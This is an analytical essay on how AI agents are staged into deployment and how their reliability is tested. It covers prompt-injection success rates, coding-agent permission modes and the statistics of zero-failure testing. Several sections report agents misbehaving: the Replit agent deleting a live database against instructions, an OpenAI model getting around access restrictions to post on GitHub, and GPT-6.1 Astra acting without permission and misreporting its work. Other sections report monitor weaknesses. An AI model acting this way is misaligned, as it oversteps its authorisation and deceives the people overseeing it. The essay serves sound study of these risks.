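The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that it could be wise to release such an agent without completely reliable protection. The figure applied to a mode in which the agent acted without approval, which Anthropic did not recommend. It was also a rate per attack, and most web pages contain no attack. Willison's objection is still stronger than the rarity of attacks suggests because, unlike with random errors, an attacker who finds a method that works can repeat it against thousands of users.

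In 2026 Anthropic opened Claude in Chrome to everyone on a paid plan and relaxed the requirement that users approve its actions. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, a classifier, which is a separate automated check, compares each action with the user's request before the agent performs it. The classifier blocks actions that don't match, and the agent can take approved actions without asking the user. Other checks scan web pages for hidden instructions. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves, but automatic approval is the default in the side panel of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

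Anthropic had much better evidence for this change than for the pilot. The attacks from the original test no longer succeeded against its newest models, even without the extra checks, so it switched to stronger attacks devised by professional testers. Of the new attacks that reached the model, 17.6% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, and 3.8% against Claude Opus 5. With the checks on, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against another current model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic judged the successful attacks to be of low severity.

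OpenAI's current figures are harder to compare with these because the companies test with different attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate of 3.77% for instructions hidden in material that GPT-5.6 Sol read while working, and about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat. An agent that opens emails and web pages is therefore more vulnerable to prompt injection than a chatbot built on the same model.

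Anthropic's gate addressed malicious instructions. A user who allows automatic approval also needs to know how often the agent will misread an honest request, and how many of those mistakes the classifier will let through. The announcement gives neither rate. Operator's 13 errors in 100 prompts came from a model that nobody uses now, but they measured how often an agent makes mistakes on honest requests, which the newer attack figures do not.

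### Why coding came early

Coding agents let developers allow open-ended work while limiting the harm from most errors. Reliability alone does not explain their early success. In October 2024, the same Claude model that performed poorly at computer use solved 49.0% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software bugs, and scored 46.0% on a simulated airline's customer-service tasks. The tests differ in difficulty, so the scores are not directly comparable. But programmers already found the model useful even though it failed about half the coding problems, while an airline could hardly have let it change bookings unsupervised.

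Software companies had ways to find and reverse coding mistakes long before language models arrived. Automated tests run a program and compare its results with the expected ones, so faults that the tests cover show up before customers encounter them. Version control stores every earlier version of the code, so programmers can discard a bad change. Many teams also require a second person to read a change before it joins the main program.

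Tests and review don't catch every error. Tests check only what someone thought to test, and a reviewer may read thousands of lines of generated code less carefully than a short change. The code may also be correct but do something the customer never wanted.

The permission modes of coding agents distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones. When OpenAI launched its Codex command-line tool in April 2025, the strictest mode required the programmer to approve every edit and every command. A second mode let the agent edit files freely but still required approval for commands, which can have effects that version control cannot undo. The loosest mode let the agent edit files and run commands without approval, inside a sandbox without internet access. Anthropic's Claude Code likewise required approval at first for file changes and commands. Anthropic later added an automatic mode and used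 the same mechanism for automatic approval in Chrome.

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a company whose service lets people build software by describing it, deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was building. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes. The agent then told him that he could not recover the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

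Lemkin's instruction did not stop the agent because it was only text, which the agent could disregard. Access controls should have prevented the deletion, but the agent could reach live data while it was still developing the application. Tests and code review would not have helped, because the agent did the damage by running a command, not by writing a faulty program that someone could inspect before release. Replit's remedy was better than a more emphatic instruction because it put the live database out of the agent's reach.

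The Replit case doesn't establish a failure rate either, but it shows that developers who rely on software engineering safeguards should check which of the agent's actions those safeguards cover.

### A pause after internal use

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a case in which the company had moved an agent back a stage. OpenAI had given some employees monitored access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry. It also behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access.

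One failure began when the model received conflicting instructions during an evaluation. OpenAI told it to report its results only on Slack, which the company used for internal messages, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model got around the restrictions on its outside access and posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record attempts used it.

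Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met an obstacle, so their safety record depended partly on giving up. The new model's persistence helped it solve harder problems but also led it to keep looking for ways past restrictions. This is a strong reason to doubt that success at one stage predicts success at the next. The older evaluations may have been accurate for short tasks but missed what happens after an hour of repeated attempts.

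OpenAI also learned from this case that approving actions one by one could fail, because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something that nobody would have approved. It built a monitor that follows the whole sequence, pauses the session when it detects a problem and lets the user decide whether to continue. OpenAI also turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions.

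Before restoring limited access, OpenAI reran a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out. A stricter judge might have rated this case by what the command could have done. OpenAI did not publish how many cases it reran or how many unwanted actions the safeguards caught or missed, so readers have to rely on its judgement. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access.

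OpenAI presented the episode as evidence for iterative deployment. It is better evidence than the company had from ChatGPT, because this time the first users were a small, monitored group and OpenAI could withdraw the model within the company. OpenAI changed the gate before reopening access, using cases from the kind of work it intended to permit. But the public submission still happened, so limiting access did not keep every error inside the company.

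### Restricting users and restricting tasks

OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen safeguards. It had also paused some training for two weeks after agents in a cyber-security evaluation compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and it held back some larger training runs until late August. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

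The release in September combined two kinds of staging:

- By user: Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow within days, as Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported.
- By task: the version for general use would review code for security flaws and repair them, but would refuse to write working demonstrations of an attack, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*.

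OpenAI also combined the two. It reserved the most advanced cyber-security functions for a small group of testers, described by Fortune (2026) as people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, and planned to follow this with a wider programme for defenders. It refused a broader range of requests from accounts it considered higher risk.

Anthropic had relied more on restricting who could use its models. In April it limited Mythos to about 50 organisations, while OpenAI planned to offer a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more widely to vetted defenders, according to Dataconomy (2026).

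Selecting users mainly reduces misuse, because a power company is much less likely than an anonymous customer to ask for help with an attack. Selection does less to prevent the system's own mistakes. An agent can delete a trusted organisation's files as easily as anyone else's, and those files may matter more. Starting with a small group helps with mistakes only if the developer watches closely and has time to learn before adding others. OpenAI had already tested Astra internally, but paying users got access only a few days after the first organisations, which left little time to learn from the first group.

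Restricting tasks helps with both problems if the restrictions are effective. Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber-security requests in a test where the requests were disguised to get past its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Partly because Astra did not refuse the other 8.5%, OpenAI added automated checks outside the model. Those checks can also stop legitimate work, and OpenAI warned that they might interrupt long tasks unrelated to cyber-security.

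OpenAI used the Hugging Face incident to build a test for unauthorised actions by the model itself. The test gave models very hard tasks and tempting but forbidden shortcuts. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to take the shortcuts in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in the institute's own simulations. The institute stressed that no real systems were involved. Both results can be right, because a model can learn to avoid one kind of overreach and remain prone to another. A test built from the last incident is therefore a poor basis, on its own, for deciding whether to release a model.

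### The release OpenAI shelved

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model sometimes continued a project without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and communicating with users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

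The reasons for this decision differ from those for refusing chatbots in 2020. OpenAI objected to GPT-6.1 Astra's unreliable compliance with permissions, not to the breadth of the tasks it would attempt. Every other limit on an open-ended agent depends on that compliance. False reports make the problem worse, because a user who checks an agent's summary instead of its actions will approve work that never happened or miss work that did.

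Jain also said that the model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop when a task grew difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The long-horizon model had shown the same combination of persistence and risk. Neither OpenAI's statements nor the press reports included the rate at which GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its scope, or the rate that would have been acceptable. The decision shows that a gate existed and that a commercially important product failed it, but another developer could not copy the gate without those rates.

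On 29 September, the day after news of the cancellation, OpenAI still introduced GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that it said had "near-Astra intelligence" for coding and computer use.

Problems during training had meanwhile led to a broader pause. On 20 September a research model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be offline. Mint reported that monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes but the training run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and using them with tools until it had added precautions. At any stage that relies on monitoring, an alert limits harm only if a person or an automatic mechanism acts on it quickly.

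OpenAI also came under scrutiny because an experimental model had accessed a database belonging to Australia's health system, according to Rai. A model can affect people who never agreed to use it, even before it has any customers. Releasing a model to one group of customers at a time does not protect these people, who depend on the limits around training and testing.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after using teams of agents to attack its own defences and fixing the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Later that month METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, said a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production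 safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That figure is large enough to rule out a single freak event, but it counts organisations and cannot be converted into a failure rate without the total number of agent tasks. It also mixes settings that should be measured separately. OpenAI pointed out in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training, so incidents there do not translate directly into a failure rate for released products.

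On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after shelving the model's predecessor. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reported that several groups of subscribers and outside developers got access at the same time, with tighter limits on risky cyber-security requests. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI made claims about the model's performance on spreadsheets, legal work and other professional tasks, and about its lower price. A customer deciding how much to delegate would also want to know how often the model exceeds its authorisation on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

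## How much testing a low failure rate requires

Suppose OpenAI told that customer that GPT-6.2 Astra had stayed within its authorisation in all of 50 tests. A model that oversteps on one task in 20 would still have about an 8% chance of passing all 50, so the result would not be enough to support a claim of a low failure rate. That would take far more tests, on tasks that resemble the work the model will do.

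### The zero-failure bound

Call the unknown failure rate p. If every case has the same chance of failing and no result affects another, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has just seen n successes wants to know how high p could be before such a run would have been implausibly lucky. By convention, testers draw the line at 5% and solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

for p. The answer is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. It is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), a paper on agents that face the same decisions repeatedly, credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). It uses the rule to decide when to stop collecting sample conversations. After 150 in a row with no new kind of decision, fewer than 2% of future conversations should contain one.

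A tester needs 299 cases without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, and 29,956 to support one below 1 in 10,000. If the true rate were 1% or more, fewer than 5% of 299-case tests would finish without a failure. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test, so a clean result alone does not make that probability 95%.

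| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

A single failure raises the number of test cases required by more than half. A tester who ran 299 cases and saw one failure could claim only a failure rate below about 1.6%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control programs in simulation, reports a similar increase at a looser standard. Supporting a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 cases with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

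Good systems often fail the zero-failure test. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a failure. A developer can reduce this problem by running more cases and allowing a few failures. Allowing two failures in 628 cases gives the same protection against a bad system and raises the good system's chance of passing to 39%.

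The developer also has to fix the number of cases in advance, as *Bellman Language Models* points out. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-case test by luck. If the developer tries again with new cases after each failed test, the chance of passing within ten attempts is about 40%. Readers of a report of 299 cases without a failure therefore need to know how many earlier tests the developer left out.

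Some failure rates required in aviation are too low to verify practically through testing alone. Regulators expect each failure condition that could destroy a large airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, supporting that figure through testing would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years.

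Manufacturers therefore rely heavily on other evidence, such as analysis of how each component can fail, and on independent backup systems. If two independent systems each fail on one demand in 10,000, both fail on only one in 100 million. A developer can't assume that two language models fail independently. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a review of methods for testing AI, cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended strongly to fail together. A second copy that checks the first may therefore miss the same errors. A spending limit enforced by ordinary software is closer to an aircraft's independent backup.

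### What the errors cost

Few uses of language models need aviation's standard. How low the failure rate should be depends on what the errors cost and how many a reviewer stops. Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. Adding the volume of work and the catch rate gives

expected loss = cases × failure rate × (1 − catch rate) × mean severity.

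The retailer's support assistant again serves as an example, with all figures invented. It handles 10,000 cases a month and gets 2% of them wrong, or 200. Of these errors, 95% cost $5 each and 5% cost $1,000 each, so the mean cost per error is $54.75.

| Human review | Errors that get through each month | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of errors | 20 | $1,095 |
| Catches 50% of errors | 100 | $5,475 |
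| None | 200 | $10,950 |

To match the first row without any review, the assistant would have to cut its failure rate from 2% to 0.2%. Supporting a claim that the rate is that low takes 1,497 cases without a failure, which is less than a week of the retailer's traffic.

But that test counts every error equally, and the $1,000 errors account for more than 90% of the loss. With a 90% catch rate, about one expensive error a month gets through, or one in 10,000 cases. To show directly that expensive errors would be no more frequent without review, the retailer would need to find no expensive errors in 29,956 cases. That is three months of traffic, and somebody would have to check every case.

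The figure of $1,095 also assumes that reviewers catch cheap and expensive errors equally often. If they caught 180 of the cheap errors and missed all ten expensive ones, their overall catch rate would still be 90%, but the remaining 20 errors would cost $10,050. The review would have saved the retailer very little, as would a better model that avoided only the cheap errors. Zhao cites a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues in which people overlooked some of a model's wrong answers, particularly on difficult questions. The retailer should therefore measure the catch rate for serious errors separately, much as researchers have measured it for professionals in medicine and law.

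In this example, review saves $9,855 a month across 10,000 replies, so it is worth paying for only if each check costs less than about 99 cents. Two minutes of an employee's time usually costs more than that. The obvious response is to review only the risky replies.

*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) offers a method for choosing which answers to release. After experts grade a pilot sample, the method compares several release rules and selects the one that automates the most work while keeping the error rate among released answers below a limit. The organisation sets this limit and the risk it will accept of the selected rule exceeding it. Experts grade the answers each rule would release because a rule that releases only easy answers will have a lower failure rate than the whole sample.

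*READY or Not* (2026) takes a similar approach to a set of clinical cases. It uses one batch to set the threshold for when the agent acts alone, then keeps that threshold fixed while testing on 375 other cases. It uses the test results to calculate a 95% lower limit on the success rate for the cases the agent handles itself. The limit doesn't cover the part of the combined result that the paper assumes rather than observes. Even if the agent had handled all 375 cases without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate would be 0.8%, which might be acceptable for drafting routine letters but would hardly be acceptable for calculating doses.

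### Long tasks

Failures on single steps add up quickly over a long task. If an agent succeeds at each step 99% of the time, independently of the other steps, and errors are never repaired, it completes about 82% of its 20-step tasks (0.99^20) and about 37% of its 100-step tasks. To complete 99% of the 100-step tasks, it could fail on no more than about one step in 10,000.

Testing single steps instead of whole tasks doesn't reduce the work. Supporting a rate below one failure in 10,000 steps requires 29,956 steps without a failure, about as many as the 29,900 steps in 299 failure-free tasks of 100 steps each. Testing whole tasks is better because the result doesn't depend on whether the steps are independent, although the tasks must still be independent of one another.

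The steps of real tasks often aren't independent, so the simple calculation can be wrong in either direction. If an agent gets every step right in 99% of tasks and every step wrong in the other 1%, its success rate is 99% per step and also 99% per task, however long the tasks are. A coding agent may also finish a long task despite many mistakes if it runs its program, reads the error messages and fixes the faults.

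An early mistake, however, can make later ones more likely. A support agent that opens the wrong customer's account at the third step may still refund the wrong person even if it does every later step correctly. Pan and colleagues cite experiments on agents that delegate work to other agents. In some of these hierarchies, agents violated authorisation more often as the chain of delegation grew longer, even when they completed more tasks, so counting only completed tasks would have shown an improvement.

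Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a mathematical limit of the same form. If each word or word fragment a model writes has at least some fixed chance of introducing an unacceptable error, and nothing later corrects it, the chance of an acceptable output falls at least exponentially with the output's length. The assumption that errors are permanent fits text written without revision much better than it fits an agent that tests and corrects its own work, so the result doesn't rule out reliable performance on long tasks.

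In Majumdar's analysis, a perfect checker that inspects the work at intervals and fixes any deviation slows the decline. Majumdar argues that checking is easier for code, where a checker can test many of the rules locally, than for poetry, where the quality of a line may depend on lines the model hasn't written yet. Real checkers miss errors, so they will help less in practice. Still, the argument supports giving an agent long tasks first where something can check the intermediate steps.

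### The unknown mix of cases

All of these calculations assume that the test cases represent real use. The overall failure rate is an average of the rates for each kind of case, weighted by how common each kind is. In another invented example, 95% of the retailer's messages are routine and the assistant fails on 1% of them, while the other 5% are unusual and it fails on 21%, so the overall rate is 2%. If unusual messages grow to 20% of the total, the overall rate rises to 5% and every loss in the earlier table becomes two and a half times as large.

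While the assistant answers only a fixed list of routine questions, the retailer can estimate the operational profile from last year's messages. Once the assistant will attempt any request, those messages are only a rough guide, because customers will discover what it can do and start asking for different things.

Some models are less sensitive to the mix of questions than others. The two uneven GPT-4o scores that Zhao cites come from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025), in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84% on the same two sets of reading questions. Raising the share of harder questions from 10% to 90% would cut GPT-4o's average score from about 87% to 59%, but Claude's only from about 89% to 85%. A developer who doesn't know the future mix has good reason to prefer the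 model with more even scores. However, nobody can check whether a model's scores stay even on kinds of request that nobody has thought to test.

Zhao recommends making a narrow claim about a model instead of rating it in general. In his illustration, a company accepts one version of a billing assistant, for one population of customers, only if the 95% upper limit on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. The estimated rate is 1.8%, but the upper limit is 2.9%, so the version fails. About 12 failures in 670 conversations would produce those figures. If the same rate held over roughly 1,400 independent conversations, the version would pass.

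A gate can use this form because it specifies the users, the version, the unit of work and the required confidence. But it suits bounded tasks best. Zhao's proposal covers language-model services rather than full agents, and he says nobody has yet validated it as a whole. The method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues excludes agent workflows and assumes that every task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. The theory is therefore least developed for open-ended agents, where developers need it most.

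### Tests that count for less than they seem

A large set of test cases can contain little information if many of them are versions of the same question. Suppose a tester writes 20 versions of each of 100 questions, and the assistant always gets all 20 versions right or all 20 wrong. The tester has 2,000 results, but only 100 are independent. If the assistant gets them all right, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3%, not the 0.15% that 2,000 independent results would give. Varying the wording and repeating cases to see whether an agent is consistent are still worthwhile, but they don't replace new cases.

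Pan and colleagues found a similar problem in records of self-driving cars on California roads, which log each time a car leaves autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo's cars seemed to be doing this slightly less often per mile. But the monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events would produce, and after allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could no longer distinguish the trend from zero. A retailer whose errors come in bursts, for instance after a change in its returns policy, could easily mistake a quiet month for an improvement.

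Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried to test how much memory between tasks would affect their method. They modelled its effect by raising the success rate on one set of questions from 91.5% to 94.0% and 94.5%, and reported that their estimates shifted smoothly. However, raising the success rate doesn't show what happens when one failure makes the next more likely, which is the greater danger for a zero-failure test.

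The person or program that grades the answers also makes mistakes. If a grader notices only 80% of failures, supporting a rate below 1 in 100 takes 373 apparently clean cases instead of 299. That is a modest increase, but the calculation assumes the grader misses failures at random. A grader who doesn't know the refund rules will pass every answer that breaks them, no matter how large the sample is.

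A system may change before its test is finished. For Zhao, the tested system includes the prompt, the filters and the sources it searches as well as the model, so a change to any of them can make earlier results less relevant. *Bellman Language Models* restarts its count whenever the mix of tasks changes. The retailer would need three months to collect 29,956 cases, yet OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra. A retailer that adopted every new version might never finish a test. It could keep an older version for longer, or carry over some of the earlier evidence by assuming that the new version is at least as good. That assumption is risky, since OpenAI's long-horizon model failed in ways that earlier models had not.

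### Combining tests with earlier beliefs

Testers usually have some beliefs about the failure rate before they start, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine those beliefs with new results. They can then estimate the probability that the next n tasks will all succeed, which users care about and which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use as their definition of reliability. If a tester begins by treating every failure rate as equally likely, 299 cases without a failure imply only about a 50% chance that the next 299 will also have none.

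The starting belief can matter a great deal, and it matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose a sceptic's starting belief is equivalent to having seen two failures in 100 cases, and an optimist's to having seen one in 1,000. After the same 299 clean cases, the sceptic expects a failure rate of 0.5% and the optimist 0.08%. After 29,956 clean cases, both would expect a rate below 1 in 10,000. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use imprecise probability, which keeps a range of starting beliefs and reports the range of conclusions.

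Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single number, but someone still has to decide which beliefs to include, and a developer eager to launch could leave out the sceptics' beliefs. The paper's numbers also need checking, because in its large-sample simulations some of the ranges for the median lie entirely outside the 90% intervals beside them, which is impossible under the paper's definitions.

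### When the task lacks an answer

Majumdar argues that some tasks have a "reliability ceiling" that training cannot raise. The ceiling is the share of uncertainty about the correct output that the input can resolve. A customer's message "Where is my order?" doesn't contain the answer, but giving the assistant the delivery records resolves that uncertainty. Other uncertainty is permanent because there is no single right answer, as with the best way to apologise for a late parcel.

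Restricting an assistant's permissions usually limits the harm it can do, but restricting what it can read may also make it fail more often. This is a reason to let it read the relevant records at the first stage, where privacy allows, without letting it change them.

The ceiling doesn't translate directly into a failure rate. It measures how far the input determines one particular output, but a customer might accept many different apologies. Majumdar allows for this by accepting outputs within some tolerance of the reference answer, but someone has to choose that tolerance. As evidence, the paper compares public tests of language models. Scores on most writing tests have levelled off well below the maximum, while the maths scores that have levelled off did so near the maximum. This fits the theory, though inconsistent grading of the writing could produce a similar pattern.

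### Rare and very costly cases

The most serious difficulty with open-ended use is that most of the expected loss can come from cases that a test will probably not include. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one request in a million leads the retailer's assistant to expose the whole customer database, at a cost of $10 million. Such exposures would add $100,000 to the expected monthly loss, about nine times the loss from all the ordinary errors without review. Yet a test of 29,956 representative cases would have only a 3% chance of including one such request. Pan and colleagues say that this pattern, in which most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic, is common among agents.

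Testers can search for such failures deliberately, but the number of faults they find is a poor measure of how often failures will occur. Zhao cites a 1984 study by Adams of nine IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults belonged to a class that would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of them would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that appears every five years would prevent 0.2. But a 5,000-year fault may still deserve attention if it could release the customer database.

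A technique called importance sampling connects the two kinds of testing. The tester includes more of the cases that are likely to fail, then reduces the weight of each result according to how much the test over-represented that case. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies this to models that solve maths problems. "Five nines" means a success rate of 99.999%, and supporting that figure by ordinary sampling would take about 300,000 cases without a failure. Importance sampling can reduce that number considerably if the tester knows where failures are likely and how often those cases occur in use. The sample must also include some failures, because the paper calculates its margin of error from the spread of the results. Without failures there is no spread, and the margin would misleadingly shrink to zero.

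For open-ended work, the tester often doesn't know where the failures are or how common dangerous requests will be. Zhao notes that reweighting can't make up for kinds of request that are missing from the sample. The retailer is therefore unlikely to be able to show by testing that its assistant will expose the database less than once in a million requests. It can instead give the assistant access only to the account of the customer it is serving, using a control that the model can't change. This limits the damage from a single mistake, even if nobody predicted the request that caused it.

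## Controlled tests of agent reliability

A small test can show how an agent fails, even if it can't rule out rare disasters. Most published tests show little about how agents fail because they run each task once and report the share completed. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran each task repeatedly, changed details that should not have mattered, asked agents how confident they were, and estimated how much harm the agents' errors could do. They compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

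### Four dimensions of reliability

The group took its four dimensions from safety standards in industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions.
- Robustness is whether it copes with changes that leave the task the same, such as a reworded request, a new date format or a tool that briefly stops working.
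- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety, in the study's narrow sense, is how often it breaks stated rules and how much harm the violations do.

Outcome consistency, the part of consistency that concerns success and failure, has a simple formula:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a given task. A result that can only be pass or fail has a variance of p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)².

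If an agent handles the same refund correctly on three attempts out of five, p (the share of correct attempts) is 0.6 and the task scores 0.04. Four correct attempts score 0.36. Five correct attempts score 1, and so do five failures, because the measure ignores accuracy.

Two hypothetical agents each attempt ten tasks five times. Agent A completes six of the tasks every time and never completes the other four. Agent B completes each task in three of its five runs. Both succeed in 60% of runs, but A's outcome consistency is 1 and B's is 0.04. A is much easier to manage, because a developer can find the six tasks it does well and give it only those.

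Five runs per task give a rough measure of consistency. An agent with an even chance of success on every task has a true consistency of zero, but it would score about 0.2 on average, because five results cannot split evenly. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for setting an absolute standard.

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it is more confident on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong. An agent that always claims 70% confidence and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't help a person decide which tasks to check.

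The group scores safety by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. An agent that commits a serious violation on 1% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a minor violation on 4%. A firm choosing between them would need frequency and severity separately, and the study reports both. It also leaves safety out of its overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare catastrophes.

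### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who run a task several times can report two very different numbers. One, usually written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The other, written pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Researchers average these values over a set of tasks. The two invented agents look identical on a single run, but their scores over five runs differ widely if B's true chance of success on every task is 60%.

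| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single run | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in five runs | 60% | 99% |
| Five successes in five runs | 60% | 8% |

A programmer whose automated tests can recognise a correct answer may reasonably care about pass@k, since the agent can try five times and the programmer can keep a version that works. For repeated work that takes effect unchecked, such as issuing refunds to a retailer's customers, pass^k is the better guide because the retailer can't choose the best of several attempts. Pan and colleagues include pass^k among the measures they recommend.

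But pass^k describes repeated attempts at the same task. If five customers each send a request drawn at random from the ten tasks, agent A also has only an 8% chance of serving all five correctly. Its consistency helps only if the retailer knows which requests the agent gets wrong and sends them to staff. The retailer can do this for a fixed list of routine questions, but open-ended work has no complete list of requests, so the retailer can't find all the failures in advance, even when they are consistent.

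### How the Princeton tests worked

The Princeton group used two existing sets of tasks. In tau-bench, an agent works for a simulated airline, talks to a customer played by a language model, and changes bookings or issues refunds under the airline's rules. It succeeds if the database ends up in the expected state. The original set had 50 airline tasks, but another team had found errors in 24 of them, so the group used the remaining 26. An agent's measured calibration improved on the corrected set because errors in the original answer key had caused some confident, correct work to be scored as wrong.

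GAIA tests general assistants with 165 questions that may require browsing the web, reading files and running code. It uses questions that people usually answer correctly, and grading is by exact match with a short answer. GAIA is open-ended under the definitions used here because nobody can list the steps in advance, although the test of success is clear. Its results may be a poor guide to performance on work with no agreed right answer, such as deciding how to respond to a fall in sales.

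Each agent attempted every task five times, with temperature, which controls random variation, set to zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, with the typing errors and abbreviations of ordinary users. They changed the data format and injected faults such as timeouts into tool calls at a rate of 20%. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

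The fault test may have been milder than that rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times before reporting the fault, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent would then have to handle a fault itself in only about 2% of calls, which could partly explain why most models scored close to the maximum.

### Structured tasks improved more

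Over 24 months, agents' reliability rose moderately on tau-bench, a customer-service test, and barely rose on GAIA, an open-ended test, although accuracy improved steadily on both. Outcome consistency remained low, as many agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They usually chose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order.

The clearest evidence that structured tasks might make agents more reliable comes from tests with reworded requests. Most of the leading models handled paraphrased requests on tau-bench with little loss of accuracy, but several did markedly worse on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an airline agent has only a few valid sequences of actions to choose from, so an agent that slightly misreads a request often still chooses the right sequence. An agent that misreads a GAIA question may start with a different web search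 and base every later step on it.

GAIA's three difficulty levels allow a partial check on the group's warning that difficulty may also explain the gap. On harder questions, costs became less predictable and confidence ratings slightly less useful, but robustness showed no clear pattern. Some models were even more consistent on hard questions, probably because they failed them every time. Difficulty therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though three levels of one benchmark are too few to be sure. GAIA agents also used the live web, where a page can change between runs, while the airline's database stayed the same. There were also only 26 airline tasks, so even an agent that passed them all could have a failure rate of about 11%, by the arithmetic of the previous section.

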